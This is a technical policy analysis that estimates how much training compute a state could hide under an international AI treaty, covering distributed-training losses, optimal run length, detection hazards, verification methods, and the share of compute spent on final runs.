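The cap rules out nodes of 16 GH200s, which have 2,304 GB of memory, and nodes of 50 A100s, which have 4,000 GB, so it affects every row of the main table from DeepSeek-V3 to Llama 3.1-405B. Nodes of 16 H100s have exactly 1,280 GB and remain legal. Two of them still reach 10^24 FLOP for $1.6 million by Rahman's figures, and the cost of the 10^26 run doesn't change either. The cap therefore makes runs in the middle of the range more expensive but hardly protects MIRI's own ceiling.

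### A few large halls

A state with tens of thousands of hidden chips does not need to use nodes of 16. A hall with 10,000 H100s is already at 625 times the cluster limit, so a cap on memory would not constrain it. Its 800 TB of memory is enough for any current model, so it would not have to overtrain a small model or split a model between sites.

Rahman cites Sevilla and Troynikov (2025), *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, which examines how a company might split a run across data centres when no single place can supply enough electricity. It concludes that a 10 GW run across 23 sites, linked by 4,800 km of fibre-optic cable, is technically feasible. An average site would draw about 435 MW, enough for some 290,000 H100s at 1.5 kW each. If the links let the sites average their corrections after every step, the replicas never diverge. Rahman's model then has no loss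 from infrequent exchange, and the main cost of splitting is the cables.

A hidden programme would be far smaller. Ten halls with 10,000 H100s each would need about 150 MW in total, 1/67 of the power in the example. But the halls resemble the 23 large sites much more than Rahman's 625 nodes in the two respects that determine L. There are few replicas, and each belongs to an operator who could afford a fast connection.

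The value of L for such halls depends mostly on how often they exchange updates. In the earlier example of ten halls training a 100-billion-parameter model, each hall needed about 1,260 Gbps for ordinary training, but only about 5 Gbps when the halls exchanged compressed updates every 30 steps. Exchanging them every two steps would need 15 times as much, or about 75 Gbps.

| Arrangement | Link per site | Likely loss (L) | Basis |
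| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten halls, exchange after every step | about 1,260 Gbps | close to 0 | same method as in one place |
| Ten halls, compressed exchange every 2 steps | about 75 Gbps | about 0.2 | Rahman's 16 nodes at 1 Gbps, which keep 82% |
| Ten halls, compressed exchange every 20 to 30 steps | 5 to 8 Gbps | 0.35 to 0.45 | Epoch AI's trend; Rahman's rows for 7 and 34 nodes |
| Hundreds of 16-chip nodes | 100 Mbps | 0.75 to 0.85 | Rahman's rows for 101 and 625 nodes |

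For a state with several hidden halls, 0.2 is a reasonable central value for the fraction of compute lost, with a range from 0 to 0.45. The upper end may be too high, because Rahman expects replicas of larger models to diverge less, and Google's 5-billion-parameter model scored almost the same when trained in eight groups as it did with ordinary training. But nobody has published a comparison for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

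At 30% utilization, 100,000 H100s would perform about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. That is equivalent to 7.5 × 10^26 FLOP in a single cluster if splitting the run loses 20% of the compute (L = 0.2), and 5.2 × 10^26 if it loses 45% (L = 0.45). Across its whole range, L changes the result by a factor of 1.8, much less than the 4.5-fold uncertainty in utilization.

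## The longest training run worth doing

Hidden chips perform more operations the longer they run, but a longer run does not always produce a better model. As long as chips and training methods keep improving, a developer who starts later with better ones can overtake one who started earlier. This limits the useful length of a run, T in the formula. At today's rate of progress, the limit is under a year. Rahman estimates it at about two years under a treaty, and it is about two and a half years for a stock of chips that its owner cannot renew.

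### How a late start can win

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, derived the limit for a developer who has a fixed budget and must finish by a fixed date. Let D be the deadline and t the date on which training starts, so the run lasts T = D − t. The developer buys the best means available at t and keeps them to the end. If those means improve at a steady rate g, the compute by the deadline is proportional to

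**e^(g × t) × (D − t).**

The first part grows as the developer waits and the second part shrinks. Setting the derivative, e^(g × t) × [g × (D − t) − 1], to zero gives D − t = 1 ÷ g, or

**T = 1 ÷ g.**

g is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor, so an improvement of 50% a year means g = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405. The next table uses that rate and a deadline five years away. Its last column gives the result in years of work with today's technology.

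| Start | Length of run | Means compared with today | Compute by the deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| now | 5 years | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| after 1 year | 4 years | 1.5 | 6.0 |
| after 2 years | 3 years | 2.25 | 6.75 |
| after 2.5 years | 2.5 years | 2.76 | 6.9 |
| after 3 years | 2 years | 3.4 | 6.75 |
| after 4 years | 1 year | 5.1 | 5.1 |

The best run lasts 1 ÷ 0.405 ≈ 2.47 years. With a deadline ten years away, the developer should wait about seven and a half years and then train for the same 2.47 years. The deadline affects the run's length only if it is less than 1 ÷ g years away, in which case the developer should start at once.

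A run that misses the best length by a moderate amount still delivers most of the maximum. A run of x times the best length delivers a fraction x × e^(1 − x) of the maximum, which is 82% at half the best length, 53% at a quarter and 74% at double.

### Estimates of the limit

The longest run worth doing depends on what improves while the developer waits. Sevilla and colleagues estimated three continuous growth rates. Chip performance per dollar grew at 0.281 a year (about 32%), and spending on training grew at 1.03 (2.8-fold). Their rate for training methods was 0.541 (72%), based on a finding that the compute needed for a given result had fallen 44-fold in seven years.

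| What improves during the wait | g | Longest worthwhile run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | 0.281 | 3.55 years |
| Chips and methods | 0.822 | 1.22 years |
| Chips and budgets | 1.31 | 9.1 months |
| Chips, budgets and methods | 1.85 | 6.5 months |

The last figure was originally 2.5 months, because the calculation used 3.84 instead of 1.03 for the growth of budgets. Sevilla and colleagues corrected the table in June 2023, but their introduction still says "less than 3 months" and their conclusion still gives 2.5 months as the lower end, both of which come from the same mistake.

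In 2025 Epoch AI lowered its main estimate, the one for chips and methods, from about 15 months to 8.6, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2. The new inputs were 1.35-fold a year for chips and threefold for methods:

1 ÷ (ln 1.35 + ln 3) = 1 ÷ (0.300 + 1.099) ≈ 0.715 years, or 8.6 months.

Nearly all of the change comes from methods. The old figure relied on image models from before 2020, and Sevilla and colleagues had already suspected it was too low. Epoch AI left out growing budgets because it believes developers can, with some engineering effort, add newly bought chips to a run already under way.

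The threefold rate has some support. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates, under which the compute needed for a given performance halves every six to eight months, or about a three- to fourfold gain a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a far higher rate, 16- to 60-fold a year for models from 2023 to 2025. Its estimate includes post-training and measures how little compute later models need to reach a level that others have already reached, which may be easier than progress at the frontier. At those rates, and with Epoch AI's figure for chips, the longest run worth doing would be only 2.7 to 3.9 months.

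### How long real runs last

The largest runs whose length is public have lasted about three months. Except for the two from 2026, the figures below come from Epoch AI, whose list ends in July 2025.

| Model | Published | FLOP | Days of training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 15 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 95 |
| Falcon-180B | 2023 | 3.8 × 10^24 | 180 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 100 |
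| Llama 3.1-405B | 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 89 |
| Grok 3 | 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 90 |
| EXAONE 4.0 | 2025 | 2.7 × 10^24 | 133 |
| EngGPT2 | 2026 | 5.5 × 10^22 | 23 |
| Beam | 2026 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 22 |

Llama's 89 days are slightly more than the 78 days its chip-hours would take on the full cluster. The 2026 entries are pre-training runs by small developers and are weak evidence about the frontier. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes 23 days of pre-training on up to 512 A100s, plus nearly three weeks for the later stages.

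Epoch AI estimates that training times at the frontier have grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and would reach the 8.6-month limit around May 2027, give or take two years. But most of the increase in training time in the table happened between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Grok 3 used 17 times as much compute as GPT-4 but trained for slightly less time. If runs lengthened 1.4-fold a year from Grok 3's 90 days, they would not reach 8.6 months until 2028.

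Falcon-180B and EXAONE 4.0 took longer to train than Grok 3, with about a hundredth of the compute. Their developers probably had fewer chips and trained for longer to compensate, as a hidden programme with a small stock might. OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, had the longest run on the list, at 296 days. That is longer than Epoch AI's current limit, and the run in MIRI's two-year scenario would be about two and a half times as long as OpenAI Five's.

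### Two false assumptions

The formula gives a reasonable upper limit on the length of a training run, but it describes poorly how developers choose that length. Two of its assumptions are false.

The formula assumes that chips improve smoothly, but a new generation arrives every year or two, and most runs are shorter than that gap. A developer who delays a three-month run by a month usually gets the same chips and has lost a month. The formula also wrongly assumes that the chips are worth nothing after the run. Companies keep using them for other models or rent them out, so buying chips for a short run just before the deadline wastes much less money than the formula implies. Sevilla and colleagues concede something similar for rented hardware, where the cheapest plan is to wait as long as possible and then train briefly on a great many chips.

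In 2023 a group of students tested the model on 95 past runs for which they could find the length and the hardware. On average, developers had used chips that were two and a half years old and gave about half as much performance per dollar as the best available. In almost every year, longer runs did not use worse chips than shorter ones, so the trade-off at the centre of the model did not appear in the data. Longer runs also got more FLOP per dollar, partly because the full cost of the chips was counted however long they ran. Still, the result means that most developers could have got more compute for their money by training longer.

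*EngGPT2*, trained in 2026 on a chip from 2020, is a recent example. Other pressures matter more to the big companies. Epoch AI believes OpenAI did not attempt a larger, months-long pre-training run for GPT-5 because its competitors were releasing strong models and it could not accept the delay.

None of this refutes the upper limit. A developer who wants the model soon as well as cheaply will train for less time than one who cares only about compute per dollar. No run in the students' data exceeded six months, so the runs broke only the tightest version of the limit, which was 5.4 months at the time. Sevilla and colleagues also defend the fixed deadline. They argue that many companies start runs at different times, so the largest model released in any quarter will come from the company whose run was closest to the best length. But the data are compatible with almost any limit above six months,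 so they give little reason to trust this particular one.

### Changing chips or methods during a run

The formula also assumes that a developer must finish a training run with the resources it started with. But developers can load a checkpoint onto a different cluster, or add chips partway through, as Google did with Decoupled DiLoCo.

Sevilla and colleagues also considered a developer that spends a growing budget on new chips during the run. This developer gains nothing by waiting for a larger budget, because it can spend later money on chips when the money arrives. The terms for budget growth cancel in the derivative, and the limit returns to 1 ÷ 0.281, or 3.55 years. In May 2026 they added a case in which the developer can add chips but has to keep the methods it chose at the start, which gives a limit of 10.2 months.

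Whether a developer can change methods midway is less clear. Some changes are easy, such as switching to better training text. Others change the network's structure, and the parameters learned so far may not fit the new design. New chips can cause a similar problem if they have different memory or work best with a number format that makes the old model unstable. Repeatedly adapting a model can also take more compute than training the final design from scratch. OpenAI kept changing the design of OpenAI Five during its ten months of training, then trained a new model from scratch with the final design. The new model needed about 20% as much training and won 98% of its games against the original.

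If a developer could freely adopt every improvement during a run, it would have no reason to start again, and there would be no limit. Real developers can adopt some improvements, so the formula's limits are too short for teams that can upgrade a run smoothly.

### A world under treaty

A treaty that slowed progress would make longer runs worthwhile. Rahman puts two sets of growth rates into the formula, one for today's market and one for a world under MIRI's proposed agreement.

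| | Today, per year | ln | Under treaty, per year | ln |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.37-fold | 0.315 | 1.06-fold | 0.058 |
| Training methods | 3-fold | 1.099 | 1.5-fold | 0.405 |
| Spending on training | 3.5-fold | 1.253 | 1.03-fold | 0.030 |
| Sum (g) | | 2.666 | | 0.493 |
| Longest worthwhile run (1 ÷ g) | | 0.375 years (4.5 months) | | 2.03 years (740 days) |

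Small changes in the inputs barely affect the first result. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives a faster rate for chips, 1.49-fold a year since 2023, which would shorten the run only from 4.5 months to 4.4. If developers could add chips during the run, the equation behind the 10.2-month figure would give about 6.3 months at Rahman's rates.

The 740-day figure is much less certain, because nobody has observed progress under such a treaty. Rahman took the slower rates from correspondence with Scher and his co-authors. Their proposed treaty aims to stop the advance of chips and methods, and he assumes it would only partly succeed. The 3% growth rate for spending is roughly that of the economy as a whole. He says the result may be generous to the evader.

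Under the treaty, methods account for 82% of the total rate of improvement, so the 740-day limit depends mostly on the guess that methods will improve by 50% a year. Rahman describes the slowdown in chips and methods as a cut of more than 75%. That is right for the yearly percentages, where methods fall from 200% to 50%. But the formula uses logarithms, and the logarithmic rate for methods falls by only 63%, from 1.099 to 0.405. Cutting that rate by 75% would bring it to about 0.275 and raise the limit from 740 days to 2.8 years.

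### A stock that nobody can renew

Rahman's evader can still buy better chips, and a little more of them each year. A state hiding a fixed stock from inspectors may be unable to buy anything. Neither Rahman nor Sevilla and colleagues treat this case, so the figures here are an application of their formula. Waiting brings no better hardware and no larger budget, which leaves only the rate for methods:

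T = 1 ÷ ln 1.5 ≈ 2.47 years, or about 900 days.

The next table compares the two cases at different rates of progress in methods. The middle column keeps Rahman's 6% for chips and 3% for spending.

| Progress in methods per year | Chips and spending still grow slowly | Fixed stock |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3-fold (today's rate) | 10 months | 11 months |
| 2-fold | 1.3 years | 1.4 years |
| 50% | 2.0 years | 2.5 years |
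| 25% | 3.2 years | 4.5 years |
| 10% | 5.5 years | 10.5 years |
| none | 11.4 years | no limit |

As progress in training methods slows, the limit on how long a run is worth doing grows very quickly and soon stops being a useful constraint. Permanent chip failures during the run lower the limit, but a failure rate of 9% a year only reduces it from 2.5 years to 2.2.

The two false assumptions matter less here. The programme is not waiting for a new generation of chips, and it already owns its hardware, so it does not have to justify buying it for a single run. It may also use the chips for other work, such as smaller experiments, before the main run starts.

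For the 100,000 H100s of the earlier examples, at 30% utilization and with no loss from splitting, the different limits give the following totals:

| Length of run | Source of the limit | FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4.5 months | today's rates | 3.5 × 10^26 |
| 740 days | Rahman's rates under treaty | 1.9 × 10^27 |
| 2.47 years | fixed stock, methods at 50% a year | 2.3 × 10^27 |

The choice between the last two rows hardly matters, but the first and last rows differ by a factor of 6.6, which is more than the whole uncertainty in utilization.

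The limit matters most for small stocks of chips. The 5.7-year run that 16 H100s would need to reach 10^24 FLOP is worthwhile only if methods improve by less than about 19% a year. If methods improve by 50% a year, an owner who kept to the 2.47-year limit would need about 37 H100s to reach the same total.

### Whether new methods would reach the hidden programme

The 50% rate is a guess about how fast methods would improve if much of the research were banned. If the ban worked, there would be few new methods to wait for, and the hidden programme would do best to start early and train for years. If research continued in countries outside the agreement, or laboratories leaked their results, the programme would benefit from methods developed elsewhere.

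The sources of past gains suggest that a cap on training would itself slow the research. Researchers have estimated that better methods made pre-training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, could account for less than 100-fold of this in small experiments. They argue that much of the rest comes from innovations whose benefit increases with the amount of compute. A hundredfold gain in eleven years is about 52% a year, so Rahman's 50% is close to the most that small-scale work would have produced when research was legal, and may be too high for a world where it is illegal. But the treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP may allow much larger experiments than those Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues count as small.

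The hidden programme could also do its own research. With 100,000 chips it could test ideas at a scale that would be illegal for everyone else, although those experiments would take chips away from the main run. A new team would also improve for a while just by learning what others already knew, including methods companies published before the ban. Its own g could therefore be well above 0.405 for the first year or two, even if research elsewhere had stopped, which would give the programme a reason to delay its largest run.

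Slow progress makes long runs worthwhile, but it reduces what a cheating programme can achieve. In the five-year example above, if methods keep improving threefold a year, a fixed stock of chips achieves the equivalent of 81 years of training with today's methods, in a run of only 11 months. If methods improve by 50% a year, it achieves the equivalent of 6.9 years, and with no progress, 5. The programme therefore loses far more from a research ban than it gains from the extra years of training.

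All of these limits concern the quality of the finished model. MIRI's ceiling counts every operation, useful or not, so an inspector who wants the highest possible FLOP count should set T to the whole time since the chips disappeared from view. To estimate the most capable model the chips could produce, 2.5 years is a reasonable upper limit for T at 50% progress a year. A programme that feared discovery would have good reason to stop sooner, since halving the run to 15 months would reduce the result by only 18%.

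## How the risk of discovery limits a run

The longer a hidden project trains, the more time inspectors have to find it. If they have a 50% chance of finding it each year, the run length with the best expected result falls from about two and a half years to about 11 months. But nobody has measured that chance, and most published judgements of it are in words rather than numbers.

### The chance of finishing

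The detection hazard, h, is the rate per year at which inspectors discover a running project. If it stays constant, the chance that a run of T years finishes first is

**e^(−hT).**

This is the same curve as for failing chips, except that one discovery ends the whole project. A 50% chance of discovery each year corresponds to h = ln 2 ≈ 0.693, because e^(−0.693) = 0.5. A six-month run then has a 71% chance of finishing, and a two-year run has a 25% chance.

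Only a discovery that stops the run counts. Governments may suspect for years that chips are missing without knowing where they are.

Suppose that an unfinished run is worth nothing. The expected compute is then proportional to T × e^(−hT). Its derivative, e^(−hT) × (1 − hT), is zero at

**T = 1 ÷ h,**

which is 1.44 years, or 17 months, at even yearly odds. At that length the project has a 37% chance of finishing (e^(−1)), whatever the value of h.

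The previous section showed that a run also loses by starting early, because methods improve at a rate g while the project is tied to old ones. That adds a factor of e^(−gT). The expected result is then proportional to T × e^(−(g + h)T), which peaks at

**T = 1 ÷ (g + h).**

If methods improve by 50% a year (g = 0.405) and the chance of discovery is 50% a year (a rate of 0.693), the best run length is 1 ÷ (0.405 + 0.693) ≈ 0.91 years, or 11 months. The table uses the same g and assumes 100,000 H100s at 30% utilization with no loss from splitting.

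| Chance of discovery per year | h | Best length from h alone | Best length with g | Chance of finishing | FLOP if finished |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0 | no limit | 30 months | 100% | 2.3 × 10^27 |
| 10% | 0.105 | 9.5 years | 23 months | 81% | 1.8 × 10^27 |
| 25% | 0.288 | 3.5 years | 17 months | 66% | 1.4 × 10^27 |
| 50% | 0.693 | 17 months | 11 months | 53% | 8.5 × 10^26 |
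| 75% | 1.386 | 8.7 months | 6.7 months | 46% | 5.2 × 10^26 |
| 90% | 2.303 | 5.2 months | 4.4 months | 43% | 3.5 × 10^26 |

Even in the last row, a finished run uses about 350 times as much compute as MIRI's ceiling allows. This stock of chips would reach the ceiling in about nine hours. If the chance of discovery is 50% per year, the chance within those nine hours is below 0.1%.

Chip failures barely change these lengths. If chips fail at a rate a, a run of T years gets (1 − e^(−aT)) ÷ a years of work from each original chip, and the best length becomes ln(1 + a ÷ (g + h)) ÷ a. At a failure rate of 9% a year, a best length of 11 months falls to 10.5. Failures matter more for a stock that a state holds for many years.

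None of this is an established result. The model by Sevilla and colleagues has no term for discovery, and Rahman discusses discovery without a formula, so 1 ÷ (g + h) is an extension of their work. It relies on four assumptions:

- The hazard is constant.
- An unfinished run is worthless.
- Chips are at risk of discovery only while they train.
- The state cares about expected compute and nothing else.

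### When the assumptions fail

The second assumption is the weakest. Engineers save checkpoints throughout a run, so a state that loses its site may still have a partly trained model. If inspectors cannot recover the checkpoints and each is worth as much as the compute used to produce it, discovery only cuts the run short. The expected compute is then (1 − e^(−hT)) ÷ h, which grows with T, so the only reason to plan a shorter run is the benefit of starting later. The best length is ln(1 + h ÷ g) ÷ h, or 17 months at even odds. If an unfinished run keeps half its value, the best length is about 14 months.

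The hazard could also rise during a run, as staff leave and records accumulate. Suppose it starts at zero and grows in proportion to time, still with an even chance of discovery in the first year. The chance of discovery within two years is then 94% instead of 75%, and the best length falls to 8.6 months. A one-off risk, such as exposure while buying the chips or moving them to a site, might deter a state from starting a run but gives it no reason to stop sooner. If that risk is 30%, every run loses 30% of its expected value, whatever its length.

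The third assumption fails if inspectors can find idle chips as easily as running ones. A project that delays its start then faces the same risk while it waits, so the hazard cancels out of the calculation and the best length returns to 1 ÷ g, about 30 months. In general, only the *extra* hazard from running the chips shortens the best length. Purchase records can expose idle chips, while electricity use and a large staff mostly expose running ones, so the best length depends on how much of the hazard comes from each kind of evidence as well as on the total.

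| Assumption, at even odds of discovery in the first year | Best length |
| --- | --- |
| All four assumptions hold | 11 months |
| An unfinished run keeps half its value | 14 months |
| An unfinished run keeps all its value | 17 months |
| The hazard rises steadily from zero | 8.6 months |
| Idle chips are as easy to find as running ones | 30 months |

The last assumption leaves out the consequences of getting caught. In cryptography, "Security Against Covert Adversaries" by Aumann and Lindell models a cheat who wants to stay hidden and is deterred once the probability of detection times the loss from exposure exceeds the expected gain. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies this to AI agreements. It argues that a state that wants to stay hidden has to succeed every time, so defenders can add methods of detection until cheating is no longer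 worth the risk, without having to make every violation impossible.

The same idea fits into the formula. Let K be the cost of exposure, measured in years of training that the state would give up to avoid it. Without the benefit of a later start, the best length becomes

**T = 1 ÷ h − K.**

If a run has even odds of being discovered each year, a penalty equal to six months of training shortens the best run from 17 months to 11. If the penalty exceeds 17 months of training, no run is worthwhile. An agreement with mild penalties therefore needs a much higher risk of discovery to deter a run. The size of the penalty, K, depends on politics and can't be estimated from a chip count.

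### Large fast runs and small slow ones

So far h has been assumed not to depend on the size of the project, which is unlikely to be true. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about secrecy inside AI companies, says that leaks become more likely when more people know about a development and when the development is more important. It adds that the demand for computing and energy is hard to hide.

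According to Rahman, intelligence work and whistleblower rewards become more effective the longer an operation lasts, which favours a short run. But a shorter run needs more hardware to reach the same amount of compute, which means more sites, more visibility and higher costs. He concludes that some evaders, including those training the most capable models, would probably attempt runs as long as the theoretical limit, which is 740 days in his treaty scenario.

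Which pressure is stronger depends on how quickly h grows with the number of chips. The next table compares three ways to perform the same 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP. In each case, a project with 100,000 chips has a 50% chance of being discovered each year.

| Chips | Length | Discovered if h is the same at any size | Discovered if h grows in proportion to chips | Discovered if h grows with the square of chips |
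| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50,000 | 2 years | 75% | 50% | 29% |
| 100,000 | 1 year | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 200,000 | 6 months | 29% | 50% | 75% |

In the proportional case, the added risk from using more chips is exactly offset by finishing sooner, so the risk depends only on the total number of chip-years. No published evidence shows which column is closest to the truth. Inspectors therefore have no good reason to expect only large, short projects or only small, long ones.

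If the hazard grows in proportion to the number of chips, extra chips also add little compute. At the rates above, a project with 100,000 H100s would do best to train for 11 months and would perform 8.5 × 10^26 FLOP. A project with a million would face ten times the hazard and do best to stop after about 50 days, with 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. Ten times the chips would therefore yield only about 50% more compute, compared with ten times as much if the hazard did not depend on size. An error in the chip count could matter much less than the basic formula implies, but an inspector cannot rely on that without knowing how h depends on the project's size.

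Rahman's prediction of very long runs holds only if the risk of discovery is low. At his growth rates (g = 0.493), a 50% chance of discovery each year would shorten the best run length from 740 days to about 308. A project that trained for the full 740 days would have a 25% chance of finishing.

### Where the evidence would come from

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, treats hidden sites as a separate verification problem. Inspectors must check that no state has undeclared AI data centres, or large scattered collections of chips, that it could use for violations. The paper covers rules on the use of thousands of chips for several months, the same scale as the examples here.

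Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification. Three use security features inside the chips or devices attached to them. The other three are whistleblower programmes, national intelligence and staff interviews, which rely on people and apply to every part of the problem, including hidden sites. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to set up, but rate the effectiveness of all three as unclear. The effectiveness of whistleblowing depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are, and that of interviews depends on whether interviewees can lie undetected.

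Supply records show where chips went. Rahman counts chip tracking among the most effective measures, particularly against training spread over many small sites, because such training wastes compute and so needs more chips in total. He recommends a registry in which owners report every possession, transfer and decommissioning. The registry could be combined with a location check, proposed by Brass and Aarne in 2024, in which a trusted server sends a chip a cryptographic challenge and times the reply. Signals in fibre-optic cable travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,000 km away. Manufacturers would need to build the check into most AI chips.

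Records tend to surface late. The diverted shipments that C4ADS described in September 2026 took place between 2023 and 2025. An 11-month run could start and finish within such a delay, although governments may learn of shipments before researchers publish them. The records also don't show what the chips compute, so they are better evidence for N than for the start of a run.

Rahman considers frontier-scale data centres impossible to hide because of their power consumption and physical size. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) write in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford, that methods needing no cooperation from the state being monitored, such as satellite imagery and intelligence, can show the broad shape of its activities, including its investments in computing and power infrastructure. They consider these methods of limited use for checking rules on computation,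 because states have no reliable way to learn in detail what other states' computers are doing.

If an agreement requires a state to declare every large cluster, an undeclared one is already a violation, and inspectors do not need to know what it computes. Satellite images, though limited, are therefore more useful for detecting hidden sites than for detecting false claims about declared ones.

Intelligence agencies can combine all of this with human sources and intercepted communications. IFP recommends that US agencies develop and deploy their own means of monitoring AI compute, which suggests that it considers the present ones insufficient. Inspections come last because inspectors usually need other evidence to know where to go. Rahman argues that combining registries, whistleblower programmes, inspections of suspect sites and ordinary intelligence work would make it possible to monitor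 distributed training again, but he does not give a probability.

If the kinds of evidence are independent, their hazards add up. Five sources that each have a 13% chance per year of exposing a project together have about a 50% chance per year. Real sources are only partly independent. For example, a tip from an employee may be what sends inspectors to a site, and the tip and the inspection then count as one source. Adding up separate estimates would therefore overstate the hazard.

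### Whether anyone has grounds for a number

No treaty limiting AI training has ever been in force, so there is no record of how many hidden projects were found or missed from which to calculate h. Baker and colleagues base their judgements on existing literature, their own analysis and 18 interviews with experts. Harack and colleagues also rely on expert judgement, and they deliberately make pessimistic assumptions. For example, they assume that training across many data centres loses almost no efficiency, so that verification has to cover small sites too. Such assumptions are sound for testing whether a verification plan would hold up, but they make the analysis a poor guide to how often inspectors would succeed.

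They judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation under an agreement signed today, but could after five years of serious effort. Much of that effort concerns declared data centres, but if it also improves the search for hidden ones, the hazard h would start low and rise. A project that began right after signing would then face less risk of discovery than one that began five years later.

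The covert-project analysis behind the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* comes closest to a numerical estimate. But its interval for the compute that China could divert is a judgement about acquiring chips and does not account for later discovery. *Plan A*, a follow-up post suggesting further work, lists covert projects among the subjects where more analysis would help most. Members of the AI Futures Project have also said that a project of about 500,000 H100e would very likely be discovered even without new technology such as reliable lie detectors, though they were more confident that it would be discovered with such technology.

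If, for illustration, "very likely" means a 90% chance of discovery over ten years, then h = ln 10 ÷ 10 ≈ 0.23, or about a 21% chance of discovery each year. The best run then lasts 19 months and has a 70% chance of finishing. So a project that inspectors will very likely find within ten years can still complete a large training run first.

The risk of discovery matters much more for plans that need many runs. Astral Codex Ten reports the AI Futures Project's calculation that a secret programme with 1.5% of existing chips would need more than ten years to gain a decisive strategic advantage, because it must also do its research with little compute. Such a programme has a 10% chance of staying hidden for ten years if the risk of discovery is 21% a year, and a one in a thousand chance if the risk is 50% a year.

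Epoch AI's detection rate for smuggling offers another rough comparison. If a quarter of diverted compute is discovered within about two years, the chance of discovery is 13% per year and the best run lasts 22 months. This comparison is even weaker, because the rate is itself based on an analogy and concerns export controls, not a treaty.

Both comparisons imply longer runs than the 11 months of the worked case, which assumes a 50% yearly chance of discovery, a round number without evidence behind it. For the length of a run, a yearly chance between 10% and 75% is a defensible range, which puts T between about 23 and 7 months. Across that range, the hazard h varies thirteenfold but T varies only by a factor of 3.5, because g also limits the run.

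## How much of the compute goes into one training run

At the three AI companies for which Epoch AI could make an estimate, the final training runs of released models took only 10% to 23% of the compute used for research and development (R&D). The worked examples so far have set S, the share of compute that reaches one model, to 1. A hidden programme's share would also be below 1, but nobody has measured it, and there are good arguments for it being either higher or lower than a company's.

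### What else the chips do

Programme compute is all the arithmetic that a developer's chips perform over some period. Final-run compute is the part that goes into making one finished model, including its post-training. The rest goes to several kinds of work:

- Experiments: developers train many smaller models to choose the network's design, the mixture of text and the settings.
- Failed runs: some runs crash, become unstable or produce a model too poor to use.
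- Data generation: existing models write text for new ones to learn from.
- Reinforcement learning: the scored attempts that train the released model belong to the final run, but developers go through the process many times while they tune it.
- Evaluation: developers test models during and after training.
- Serving: finished models answer users' requests.

The best measurements come from small, open developers. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, counted the chip-hours behind Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI. The runs that produced the released models took 18% of the 8.34 million H100-hours, and development took the other 82%. The biggest model, a 32-billion-parameter version that reasons at length before answering, accounts for about 15%. Final runs took about half of the compute for the institute's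 earlier models, which had fewer training stages.

In pre-training, 31.5% of the hours went into the final runs, because one long run is large compared with the tests before it. In every later stage, the share was below 9%. For the reasoning models, whose attempts averaged over 10,000 tokens, reinforcement learning used more compute than any other part of post-training. The chips that updated the model spent about 75% of their time waiting for new attempts.

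The 8.34 million hours leave out data generation, which took another 4.9 million hours on AMD processors that drew about a third of an H100's power. Adjusted for power, that is 1.6 million H100-hours, more than all the final runs together. The final models' share rises to about 31% if an inspector counts data generation as part of making them, and falls to 15% if the inspector counts it as overhead, so this choice alone can change S by a factor of two.

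*Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) draws on the training logs of Moshi, a speech model from the French laboratory Kyutai. Final training took less than 4% of the compute. Design and tuning took 71%, debugging and failed runs almost 14%, and the remaining 11% went to safety analyses and ablations, in which developers retrain a model without one feature to see whether it mattered. Periodic evaluation during the runs used about 7% of the compute. Of the 3,534 runs, 13% used nearly 89% of the compute.

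### What companies spend on final runs

For large companies, outsiders have to work from spending. Epoch AI based its estimate for OpenAI on press reports of documents that investors saw in September 2024, which partly relied on projections. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute and $1.8 billion for inference that year. They also listed $1 billion for research compute, which was one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which brings research compute to $2 billion and total R&D compute to $5 billion.

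It then estimated the cost of the final training runs for the models OpenAI released or announced over about a year. For GPT-4.5, it multiplied 40,000 to 100,000 H100s by 90 to 165 days and a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. For the other models, it started from FLOP estimates. The total is about $500 million, or 10% of R&D. The middle of the GPT-4.5 ranges gives roughly $400 million, so the largest model took perhaps 8%.

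*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, March 2026) is the latest version of this comparison. It adds MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that had to disclose their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Denain and Wu converted the FLOP of each released model to chip-hours, assuming 15% to 35% utilization for pre-training, and multiplied by the same range of rental prices. MiniMax's result depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share of MiniMax's R&D compute spending that went to final training runs drops from 22.6% to about 12%.

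| Developer | Share that went into final runs | Measured in | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 9.6% | R&D compute spending | Denain and Wu |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | 12.3% | R&D compute spending | Denain and Wu |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | 22.6% | R&D compute spending | Denain and Wu |
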